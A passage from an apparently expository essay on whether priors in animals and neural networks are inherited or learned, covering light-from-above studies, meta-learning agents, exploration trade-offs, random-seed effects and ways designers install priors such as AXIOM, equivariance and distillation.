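Colombo also cites a study by Yaniv Morgenstern and colleagues, in which barely visible lighting cues, such as faint shadows, overrode the assumption that light comes from above. This is weaker evidence that experience can change the prior. A viewer who sees a shadow pointing upwards may conclude that this light is below, and still expect the next one to be above. The shadow changes the posterior but may not change the prior. Morgenstern's experiment shows that the prior has little weight compared with even poor evidence.

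Children's judgements change with age, but this behaviour is also hard to interpret. Rhiannon Thomas and colleagues tested children between 4 and 12 and found that they used two priors, one that light comes from above and one that shapes bulge outwards. Older children gave more weight to the light prior and less to the bulge prior than younger children did.

One prior can mask another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a young child gives bumps a probability of 0.8 and overhead light a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. A disc that is bright at the bottom is either a bump lit from below (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) or a dent lit from above (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), so the probability of a bump is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. For a disc that is bright at the top, it is 0.86. The child calls both discs bumps and seems to have no assumption about light. An older child, with 0.6 for bumps and 0.9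 for overhead light, calls the bright-bottomed disc a dent, which now has a probability of 0.86. An experimenter who recorded only the shape each child named might conclude that the assumption about light had appeared between the two ages, when it had only grown stronger.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that children are late to assume that light comes from above because, until they can walk, light doesn't come from a consistent direction relative to their bodies. That would make the assumption learned. Turning the standard test image by 90 degrees, so that the shading runs from side to side, weakens the impression of depth for people. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* reports that the same turn strengthens it for chimpanzees, which seem to assume that light comes from the side. Both species evolved under the same sun, and neither inheritance nor learning from overhead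 light explains the difference without a further assumption, for example about posture or how the animals hold their heads.

### Hard to change, or hard to learn?

Colombo thinks that researchers who call the light-from-above prior innate conflate two questions. The first is whether the prior is rigid, meaning that it develops in much the same way whatever environment the animal grows up in. The second is whether a general-purpose learning mechanism could have acquired it without inherited knowledge specific to lighting. Hershberger's experiment and the experiments on adults and children are mainly about the first question.

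As with the agents and their marbles, whether a prior can still change is only weak evidence of where it came from. Adams's results suggest that the prior isn't rigid, but adults who can shift the assumption in an afternoon might still have been born with it.

Colombo points out that the same assumption about light affects how people search a scene, judge shapes and judge how much light a surface reflects. Colombo takes this as a sign that people learned the assumption through some general mechanism. This is weak evidence, because a single inherited assumption could also affect all three. A stronger test would be to give an animal's experience to a general learner that has no inherited knowledge of the subject, and see whether it ends up with the same prior.

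### Networks as comparison animals

An artificial network has no ancestors, so it can serve as a learner without inherited priors. If it acquires a prior from the same experience an animal had, the animal need not have inherited that prior. If it fails to acquire the prior, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be a worse learner than the animal.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, ran this test on shape. Chicks that grow up with a single object can soon recognise things by shape, and Pandey and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that shape perception is innate, since one object seems far too little to learn it from. They built a virtual copy of the rearing chamber, recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving around in it, and trained networks on them to treat images that occurred close together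 in time as similar. The networks grouped new objects by colour before training and by shape afterwards. Their learning depended on how many views of the object they received, and the networks failed to learn about shape when the simulated chick could not move or look around freely.

So a prior that appears early, even in an impoverished world, may still be learned. But Pandey and colleagues had built into these networks the rule that nearby moments belong together. They also altered the training images at random, changing the colours in 80 per cent of them, which pushes a network to rely less on colour. They later found that a simulated retina could replace these alterations. If real chicks learn shape in the same way, they inherit an eye and a learning rule that make shape easy to learn, but no knowledge of shape itself.

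Networks can also show that a learned prior may be as hard to change as an inherited one. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, trained mice and networks on the same timing task. A mouse smelled an odour twice, for either two or five seconds each time. It could get water by licking after the second odour if one was short and the other long, in either order, but had to refrain if both were short. Half the trials were short-short, and the rest were split between short-long and long-short.

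Mice need simpler training before they can learn the full task. The standard training includes both rewarded patterns, but Bowler and colleagues gave some mice only the short-long pattern. Those mice learned to lick after any long smell. They kept doing so on the full task, where this was correct in 75 per cent of trials but wrong in every long-short trial. They still had not found the better strategy after eight days, by which time most mice with the standard training were proficient. Bowler and colleagues had predicted this mistake before testing the mice, using networks that made it after the same restricted training.

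These mice were adults, so the study concerns the order of training rather than early life. In University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026), the senior author, Jim Heys, compares this order to learning algebra before calculus. Someone who saw the mice only on the full task might well have mistaken their habit for an instinct, because it was uniform and resisted correction. Chance can also make a large difference. When the simpler training contained only the long-short pattern, some networks later did almost as well as those with standard training, but many others failed. These networks had the same design and kind of training, and differed only in their random starting weights and the noise they encountered during training.

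A third comparison is between rats' choices after correct answers and their choices after errors. In *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020) had ten rats listen to a mixture of two tones and go left or right depending on which was louder. In some blocks of 200 trials the correct side repeated 70 per cent of the time, and in others only 20 per cent. The rats learned the pattern and used it when the sound was unclear, but only after a correct answer. After an error they ignored it until they got another answer right. They had evidently kept their estimate of the pattern while it had no effect on their choices, so anyone who watched them only after errors would have concluded that they had no such prior.

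Rats ignore the pattern after an error, even though they could still use it. With only two sides, a rat that goes left and gets no water can work out that right was the correct side, so it knows as much about the sequence as it would after a success. Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, found that networks trained only on this task learned to use the pattern after both outcomes and outperformed the rats. They also trained networks that started on a task with more than two options, where an error rules out one option but leaves several, and so gives much less information about the correct one. These networks learned to ignore the pattern after errors and continued to do so in the two-option task, as the rats do.

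Molano-Mazón and colleagues suggest that rats have a prior that evolved in natural environments, where successes are usually more informative than failures. The networks show that such a history could produce the rats' mistake, but not that the history was evolutionary, because the first task could equally represent the rat's own life before the experiment, which also offered more than two options. A limit on the brain's wiring could also look like a prior about the world. In the abstract of a talk, Molano describes networks whose connections could carry only a small number of independent patterns of activity. Those limited to two patterns behaved much like the rats, while less restricted ones came closer to the best strategy. Controlled rearing could test the role of earlier experience. If rats that had only ever faced two-option problems still ignored the pattern after errors, their earlier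 experience would be an unlikely cause, but an evolved prior and a wiring limit would both remain possible.

### How much can a genome specify?

An animal inherits everything through its genome, except what it gets from its parents' bodies and behaviour. Zador compares the size of the human genome with the amount of information needed to list the brain's connections.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 100 trillion connections in total. Specifying where one connection goes means picking out one neuron among 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits. Listing 100 trillion connections this way would take about 3.7 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times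 what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is easily large enough to list the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes a little over 8 bits, so listing the target of every connection takes only about 58,000 bits, and the genome has roughly 100 million letters. The wiring is largely the same across worms of the same inbred strain.

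A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A very short rule, such as connecting every neuron in a grid to its four nearest neighbours, can determine a huge number of connections. Zador thinks the bottleneck may help by favouring rules that work in many parts of the brain over details that suit only one. For instance, the visual and auditory cortices are wired quite similarly.

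Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Other things being equal, a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local ones are. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so they inherit the ability to make maps but learn what each map contains.

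The genome's size is compatible with animals inheriting many priors or few. A gigabyte is too little to specify every neural connection, but it can hold many priors. Nine bits are enough to specify one direction among 360, so the genome could easily store the fact that light comes from above. It is harder to connect that fact to whichever circuits end up interpreting shading.

### Rewards for a general learner

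One way around this problem is for evolution to supply a general learner and signals that direct its learning. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out a detailed version of this idea, in which the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, starts with nothing useful in it and learns everything from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genome. It produces rewards, reflexes and basic drives, and has its own crude senses.

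A fear of spiders could develop from a hard-wired detector in the brainstem that responds to small, scuttling things and triggers a fright. The fright also acts as a teaching signal for part of the learning subsystem, which learns to predict such reactions from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. After a few frights, it predicts one whenever the cortex represents a spider, so the thought of a spider is enough to cause fear. The genome would need to contain only a detector for scuttling and a rule for learning from it, not a concept of spiders.

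Imprinting fits this account well. Versace and Vallortigara describe a proposal that chicks have one mechanism, CONSPEC, that directs them towards anything with the general features of a caregiver, such as a face-like pattern, and another, CONLERN, that learns what a particular individual looks like. Controlled rearing can separate the two by exposing chicks to an unusual object. A chick that spends its first day with an orange tube may become attached to the tube, because it inherits the drive to become attached but learns the object of that attachment from experience.

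Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly specify many human values and biases, and that they must instead grow out of learning guided by simpler inherited signals. People learn concepts such as death or family during their lives, and where and how a brain stores them depends on the person's experience and on chance details of brain development. The genome is fixed before any of this happens, so it can't specify where the concept of death will be stored, and therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants a neural network to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code to find the network's concept of a tree, because the network hasn't learned it yet.

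The word "directly" matters here because Turner accepts that genes influence what people come to value, and does not dispute inherited reactions to things the senses can detect without learning, such as a dark patch or a sudden movement. The deer mice are therefore not a clear counterexample, since a mouse could produce a complex burrow from a few inherited digging habits without any concept of a burrow.

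The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that twin studies find many human values to be heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. This shows that genes influence values, but not how they do so. Two people whose inherited reward signals differ in strength could learn different values from similar lives. Their values would then be heritable even if the genome had no access to any learned concept.

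A more serious objection is that learned concepts may not be so hard to locate. Zador notes that humans and other primates have a particular area of cortex that specialises in faces. If development and ordinary experience reliably put certain kinds of knowledge in roughly the same place, evolution could exploit that. Wiring rules vary over many generations and selection keeps those that happen to work, so the location need not be known in advance, as it must be for Turner's engineer. This seems plausible for broad categories that every member of a species meets early in life, but much less so for an abstract concept like death, which people acquire at different ages and in different ways. Turner's argument is best taken as a claim about what is difficult for evolution, and the difficulty probably varies from concept to concept.

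Evolution can also change how easily an animal learns to associate two things, without specifying either in detail. Rats readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but have trouble with the reverse pairings. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment in which Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens bred fruit flies for dozens of generations in conditions where either colour or odour went with a bad taste. The results supported the idea that how well a fly learns an association depends partly on how reliable it was for the fly's ancestors. Dunlap and Stephens could test this because they controlled the ancestors' experience as well as the fly's own, which nobody can do for a chimpanzee or a child.

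## When does training produce a learner and when a fixed response?

Researchers can choose every task an artificial network trains on, then test whether the trained network adapts to its surroundings or does the same thing everywhere.

### How a range of tasks becomes a prior

Most of these experiments use memory-based meta-learning. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state, its memory, from one step to the next. As in Binz and colleagues' insect example, the outer loop adjusts the network's weights and the inner loop changes only its memory.

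Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this leads to Bayesian behaviour. In a simple case, a network learns to predict coin tosses:

1. The designers pick a coin at random from some range of biases and reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads, using only its memory and the result of the previous toss.
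3. After each toss, the network incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up.
4. After many coins, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, and the process starts again.

The network never receives a coin's bias, so it can reduce the penalty only by using the tosses. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common. Of the training coins that land heads on the first toss, two thirds land heads on the second, because coins that favour heads are over-represented among them. The forecast with the lowest average penalty after one head is therefore 2/3, and training pushes the network towards it. Bayes' theorem gave the same value, 0.67, for a marble bag with a prior of Beta(1, 1). If the designers had drawn the coins from Beta(0.1, 0.1), the same training would have pushed the forecast towards 0.92. Designers can therefore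 install a prior of their choice by changing the distribution of training coins.

After training, the weights and the starting memory hold the prior, and the changing memory acts as the posterior. An ideal predictor of these coins needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h+1)/(n+2). Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed a pattern closely resembling the grid of possible head and tail counts.

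A network might also become a meta-learner without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues consider a network trained on one long stream of data with no separate tasks. If its memory has a finite number of states, it must return to at least one of them again and again. Each return works like a reset, and the data that follow work like a new task. This argument is theoretical, and they do not demonstrate it. If it is right, designers will have little control over what such a network learns to learn.

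### Do trained agents match the Bayesian ideal?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known Bayes-optimal solution, meaning the one that does best on average given the prior. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average rewards and must balance trying both against using the one that looks better. The ten networks trained on each task differed somewhat early in training, but all ended up behaving almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent.

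They then compared the agents' internal workings by training a separate network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's, inserting the translated state, and checking whether the output stayed the same. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained networks store more information than they need. A Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because its state depends only on the counts of heads and tails. A trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, and the counts don't determine which of the two the translation should produce.

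Reading a posterior out of a network's memory does not show that the network uses it. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks' states often translated well into Bayesian ones. A random network's memory tends to preserve its whole history, so a flexible translator can compute the counts itself.

The match is also weaker on harder tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the translation test on a wider set of problems. Standard agents usually earned close to the best possible reward, but their internal states were further from the Bayesian ones than those of agents also trained to predict their next observation. In one task, one of ten levers is good, and an eleventh gives little reward but reveals which one it is. The standard agent learned to pull the eleventh lever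 first but did not consistently use the information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that on simulated movement and robotics tasks the same kind of agent improves a little at first and then hardly at all.

### When it pays not to learn

The Bayes-optimal agent for a task may not learn anything. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, show this with a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm gives an average reward of μ, which is drawn once per agent's life from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σl, and a life lasts T pulls.

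The uncertain arm is better when μ is above 0, a threshold that lies 1/σp standard deviations above the mean of μ. This happens in 2.3 per cent of lives when σp = 0.5 (two standard deviations) and in 31 per cent when σp = 2 (half a standard deviation).

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain arm n times and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the n that maximises

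−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0 | μ)]

The first term is the cost of exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is the expected reward from the remaining T − n pulls. The agent uses the uncertain arm for these only if μ̂, its estimate of μ, is above zero, and E averages over all the values μ might have. The estimate combines the prior mean of −1 with r̄, the average of the n payments, and weights each by its precision:

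μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²)

If n is 0, the agent has only the prior to go on and takes the safe arm for life, which earns 0.

| σp | σl | T | Lives in which the uncertain arm is better | Best number of exploratory pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 31% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 31% | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 31% | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 31% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 31% | About 17 |

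(These figures follow from the formula. For the spread of μ̂, the paper's appendix gives the variance of the posterior where the formula needs the variance of the estimate, and the table uses the latter.)

In the first row, the agent should not explore because the uncertain arm is so rarely worth choosing. Even if a single pull revealed μ exactly, it would be worthwhile only in a life of at least 237 pulls. In the second row, life is too short, and in the fifth, the payments are too noisy. At first, more noise calls for more exploration, because the agent needs more pulls to get a usable estimate. But somewhere between σl = 9 and σl = 10, the best number of exploratory pulls drops from eight to zero. A longer life moves this boundary to a higher σl, and at T = 200 exploring is worthwhile again.

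The fifth row is the most surprising because the agent should never try the uncertain arm, even though that arm is better in 31 per cent of lives and yields an average of about 1.3 per pull in those lives. On average, the agent would lose more reward by finding out whether the arm is better than it would gain from knowing. (An agent that could stop early after poor rewards would do slightly better than the formula allows, so the true boundary lies a little further out.) Lange and Sprekeler's result suggests that evolution may hard-code responses to things that vary a great deal between individuals but take too long to learn, as well as to things that stay the same, as people often assume. An innate response is therefore weak evidence that the ancestral environment was uniform.

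Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on bandits with many combinations of σp and σl. They tested each network on bandits where μ was always −1, so every pull of the uncertain arm counted as exploration. The networks explored in roughly the conditions where they should according to the formula, and the boundary moved with the length of life as expected.

A similar pattern appeared in a small maze with three rewards. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of eleven. Each time the agent reached a reward, it went back to the start. Agents trained with lives of 10 steps walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained with 20 steps looked for the medium reward, and those trained with 50 looked for the large one. Agents trained with short lives kept going to the small reward even in a life of 100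 steps, which gave them plenty of time to search. A fixed response that suited the training can therefore persist after deployment, when it no longer makes sense.

### The same training, two kinds of agent

Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks on a bandit close to the boundary, on the side where learning is slightly better. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other chance events in training. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted much the same strategy.

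The formula helps explain the split. With σp = 2, σl = 9 and T = 100, an agent that never explores earns 0, and one that explores eight times earns 1.14 on average over its life. An agent that explores only once or twice earns about −0.84, because exploring lowers its reward and provides too little information to be useful. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that explores very little may do better by giving up exploration, while one that explores more may do better by exploring even more. The advantage of learning is also hard to detect, because the standard deviation of the explorer's earnings from one life to the next is about 90, far larger than the average gain of 1.14.

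An auditor who has the full training specification (the tasks, the rewards, the length of a life, the network's design and the training algorithm) may therefore still not know whether the trained network is a learner. Knowing the seed would help only if the auditor could repeat the training exactly. Averages over many networks can also mislead. If half the networks explore eight times and half never explore, the average is four, even though no network explores four times.

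Testing the finished network is a better approach, but the auditor needs to watch the start of each life. With the numbers above, an explorer stops pulling the uncertain arm in 83 per cent of lives, and from the ninth pull on it behaves just like a network that never learns. An auditor who can see inside the network can also check its memory. Lange and Sprekeler found that the memory of a network that learned settled into one of two states depending on which arm was better, while the memory of one that did not learn always settled into the same state.

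The seed matters most when two very different strategies perform almost equally well. Mikulik and colleagues' tasks were probably not near a point where this is true of learning and not learning, which would explain why their ten networks all converged on one solution. For a realistic set of tasks, nobody has a formula that shows where those points are.

### Does this hold for larger models?

Lifetime length has a rough counterpart in the training of language-model agents. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on games and a shopping task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, treats each attempt at a task separately. Their method gives the model three attempts in a row, has it write notes on what went wrong, and credits early attempts with part of the reward from later ones.

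In Minesweeper, the best ordinary agent succeeded on its first attempt 52 per cent of the time and within three attempts 55 per cent of the time. Extra attempts helped little because it tended to repeat itself. The agent rewarded across attempts succeeded only 44 per cent of the time on its first attempt, but 74 per cent of the time within three. As with the bandit agent, exploring lowered its success at the start and improved it later. Giving more weight to later attempts did not always help, and the best weight varied between tasks.

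Exploration does not always require a long horizon. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents on a three-armed bandit kept exploring, with no appreciable loss of performance, when rewards from later episodes no longer counted in training. This may be because, if no arm looks better than the others at the start, an agent loses nothing by trying one at random. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, by contrast, exploring means giving up a safe option.

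The effect of the seed also appears in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes training runs on varying numbers of image-labelling tasks. Near a threshold of about 6,000 tasks, the network in almost every run had either memorised its training tasks or found a general method for learning new ones. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute such splits to a race between two circuits. Close to the threshold, the circuits form at similar speeds, so either can form first. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some seeds produced agents that solved several types of new equation, while others produced agents that mostly solved the easiest type and otherwise went round in short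 loops.

Larger models seem less sensitive to the seed, at least for any given skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion weights, randomised part of it in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at chance level or better. When questions made up more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies learned the format. With a model three times the size, all the copies learned it even at 10 per cent. The experiment tested a skill learned in training, rather than an ability to learn afterwards.

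Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether models could continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt, a basic form of in-context learning. They compared five model sizes, with ten versions of each that differed in their random seed. At the smaller sizes, some versions never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten did, although at different points in training. These models are tiny by current standards, so whether a large model learns this skill is very unlikely to depend on the seed. A skill at the limit of what the large model can learn still might, but few developers could afford to train ten copies to find out.

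The length of training can matter as much as the seed. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns. A model can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can use a more general method and estimate the urn's mix from the balls themselves. Both methods use evidence from the prompt, but memorising has a hard bias because it gives no weight to any urn outside the training set. The models memorised when there were few training urns and used the general method when there were many. With a number in between, they started with the general method and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Training favours the general method early on because it is simpler, but memorising fits the training data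 better, and that advantage outweighs simplicity as the data accumulate.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a similar switch in small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, and traced the two methods to separate circuits (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*). Their evidence suggests that the switch never happens above a second, higher threshold of variety, because the network can no longer memorise all the processes. Below that threshold, a model saved halfway through training may handle new tasks that the finished version cannot, so an auditor has to test the version that the developer releases.

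## Can designers give a learning system a prior of their choice?

Designers can give a network a prior that coins are lopsided by training it on lopsided coins. For most real problems, the range of tasks is harder to specify, so designers have looked for other ways to install a prior. They can write it into the system as explicit structure, build it into a network's architecture (the way its parts are arranged), or instil it through less direct kinds of training data. Whichever method they choose, the system then learns from its own experience and may lose the prior.

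### Writing the prior down

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name, developed by the company VERSES with university researchers, that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It contains no neural network. Its designers built in the assumption that every image consists of objects, each a blob with a position, colour and size. They also assumed that an object always moves according to one of a set of simple rules, such as falling, sliding or bouncing, shared by all objects. Which rule applies depends mainly on the object's own state, the player's action and the nearest other object.

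AXIOM learns the rest while it plays, including how many objects there are, which belong to the same type, how each type moves and which events win or lose points. When nothing it has learned explains a new frame well, it adds an object, type or rule. Every 500 frames, it looks for groups of similar events to merge. If it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those events lets it predict the same loss anywhere along the bottom.

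The team compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network agents known for learning from relatively little data. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps each, which is enough for a person to learn them. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, told the interaction distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
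| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

The standard AXIOM did best of the three agents in six games and tied for first in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* describes it as at least on par in every game. Its low score in Cross was partly due to another feature the designers had built in, a bonus for exploring situations the agent knows little about. Removing the bonus raised its score in Cross from −68 to −7 but lowered its score in Bounce from 27 to 8.

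The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions. The team that built AXIOM designed them with single-coloured shapes, smooth motion and few interactions. The results therefore show how much a well-matched prior can speed up learning, but they are weaker evidence of how AXIOM would perform in environments its designers did not create. *AXIOM* acknowledges that its core priors were engineered by hand, and that more complex games such as Minecraft would require a way to learn them from data.

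The last column of the table shows that the same piece of knowledge can be either learned or built in. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the designers supplied that distance, the agent scored higher in nine of the ten games because it no longer had to use steps to learn it. But the designers had to tune the distance separately for each game.

AXIOM's built-in prior is easy to find after learning because learning never changes it. The agent stores what it learns in separate parts of the model, which an engineer can read as positions, colours and expected rewards. In Explode, the team changed the colour or shape of every object halfway through the run. New shapes caused little trouble, but new colours made AXIOM treat familiar objects as new types and relearn how they moved, so its score dipped before recovering. The team could prevent this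 by setting AXIOM to identify objects by shape alone. It then matched each recoloured object to its old type and kept what it had learned. This changed a built-in assumption without disturbing the learned knowledge, which is much harder to do in a neural network.

### Building a symmetry into a network

A cat is still a cat if it moves a little to the left. Designers of image networks have long built this fact into the architecture. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of an image, so a filter that detects an ear in one corner detects it in every other corner too. The property is called translation equivariance. A function f has it if shifting the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then shifting the output:

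f(T x) = T f(x)

Here x is an image and T is the shift. If the output is a label instead of an image, there is nothing to shift, so the output should stay the same.

Real networks satisfy this equation only approximately, so Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, developed a way to measure how far they depart from it. They shift the image by a tiny distance t, run the network, shift the output back, and ask how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

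L f(x) = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x)] at t = 0

This rate of change, called the Lie derivative, is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. Suppose a classifier's probability for "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.88 when the picture moves by a tenth of a pixel. The derivative is about −0.2 per pixel. Squaring the derivative, averaging over many images and dividing by the number of outputs gives one error score per network. Because the derivative obeys the chain rule, Gruver and colleagues could work out how much of the error came from each layer.

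Much of it came from aliasing. A digital image records brightness only at certain points, so a pattern too fine for the grid looks like a coarser one. On a grid eight pixels wide, a wave with seven cycles can give the same pixel values as a wave with one cycle. When the scene shifts, the apparent one-cycle wave moves by the wrong amount and in the wrong direction, much as a spoked wheel can seem to turn backwards in a film. Convolutional networks cause aliasing when they shrink an image between layers and when they apply simple non-linear functions to every number. The sliding filters handle whole-pixel shifts correctly, but other parts of the network introduce errors when the shift is smaller.

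Vision transformers have no sliding filters beyond an initial step that cuts the image into patches, so they must learn from data that position does not matter. Gruver and colleagues measured translation equivariance in hundreds of trained image networks and found that vision transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant regardless of architecture.

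These networks differed in both training and design, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Still, it shows that an architectural prior may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour its designers wanted. Training cannot remove a convolutional network's sliding filters, and in that sense the designers' prior survives training. But ranking the trained networks on that behaviour by their architecture alone would often have given the wrong order. The Lie derivative also covers only very small changes, so a network with a low error might still fail when an object moves halfway across the picture.

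### Symmetries a transformer learns from copies

Engineers often train vision transformers with data augmentation, which means adding shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the training examples. The expectation that rotation doesn't matter is then a trained-in prior. Some designers now prefer this to building the symmetry into the architecture. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had equivariance in its architecture, and AlphaFold 3 dropped it.

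In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which symmetries a plain transformer can learn from a limited number of altered copies of its training examples. Their small network classified objects, such as furniture, from sets of points in three-dimensional space. It easily learned to ignore changes of position, orientation or size, although on realistic objects rotation took more copies than the other two. Combinations of these changes were harder. Stretching and shearing, which alter the angles between lines, were harder still, and adding many more copies did not close the gap. Transformers therefore have an inductive bias that makes some priors easier to learn from data than others, and designers who want a harder one have to work against that bias.

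The learned symmetries also generalized beyond the training examples. In one test, the network was trained only on small changes of position, orientation or size and then tested on larger ones. It was nearly as accurate on rotated objects as PointNet, which has special modules for turning an object to a standard orientation. It did slightly better than PointNet on shifted objects, while a simpler network called DeepSets did little better than guessing.

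Santos-Escriche and colleagues then looked inside the transformer to see how it became insensitive to rotation. A transformer computes a score from the coordinates of two points, and this score helps determine how much one point influences the other. In the simplest case, the score multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For the points (3, 4) and (1, 2), this gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. A quarter turn moves the points to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the score is again 8 + 3 = 11. If the second coordinate counted double, the turn would change the score from 19 to 14. A network can therefore become insensitive to rotation by learning to weight all directions equally. The weights need to be only roughly equal, because only the differences between scores matter. After training on 16 rotated copies of each object, the pattern of influence between points barely changed when the researchers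 rotated objects that were not in the training data.

So a prior that designers instil through data can leave a recognisable mechanism in the trained network. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not test whether the mechanism would survive further training on something else.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior

Symmetries are unusually simple priors. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to instil a much richer one, a preference for languages with simple rules. Their method has three steps:

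1. Write the prior as a Bayesian model. Theirs builds artificial languages by randomly combining a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of". A language might consist of every string with one A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B (ACF, ACCB and so on). Languages that need fewer operations are more probable.
2. Draw many languages from this model, and draw example strings from each language.
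3. Meta-train a neural network on them. A copy of the network studies some strings from one language and takes a test on others. The training algorithm then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the next copy will learn that language better.

The third step uses Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which puts the prior in the starting weights. Learning a new language then changes those same weights, unlike in memory-based meta-learning.

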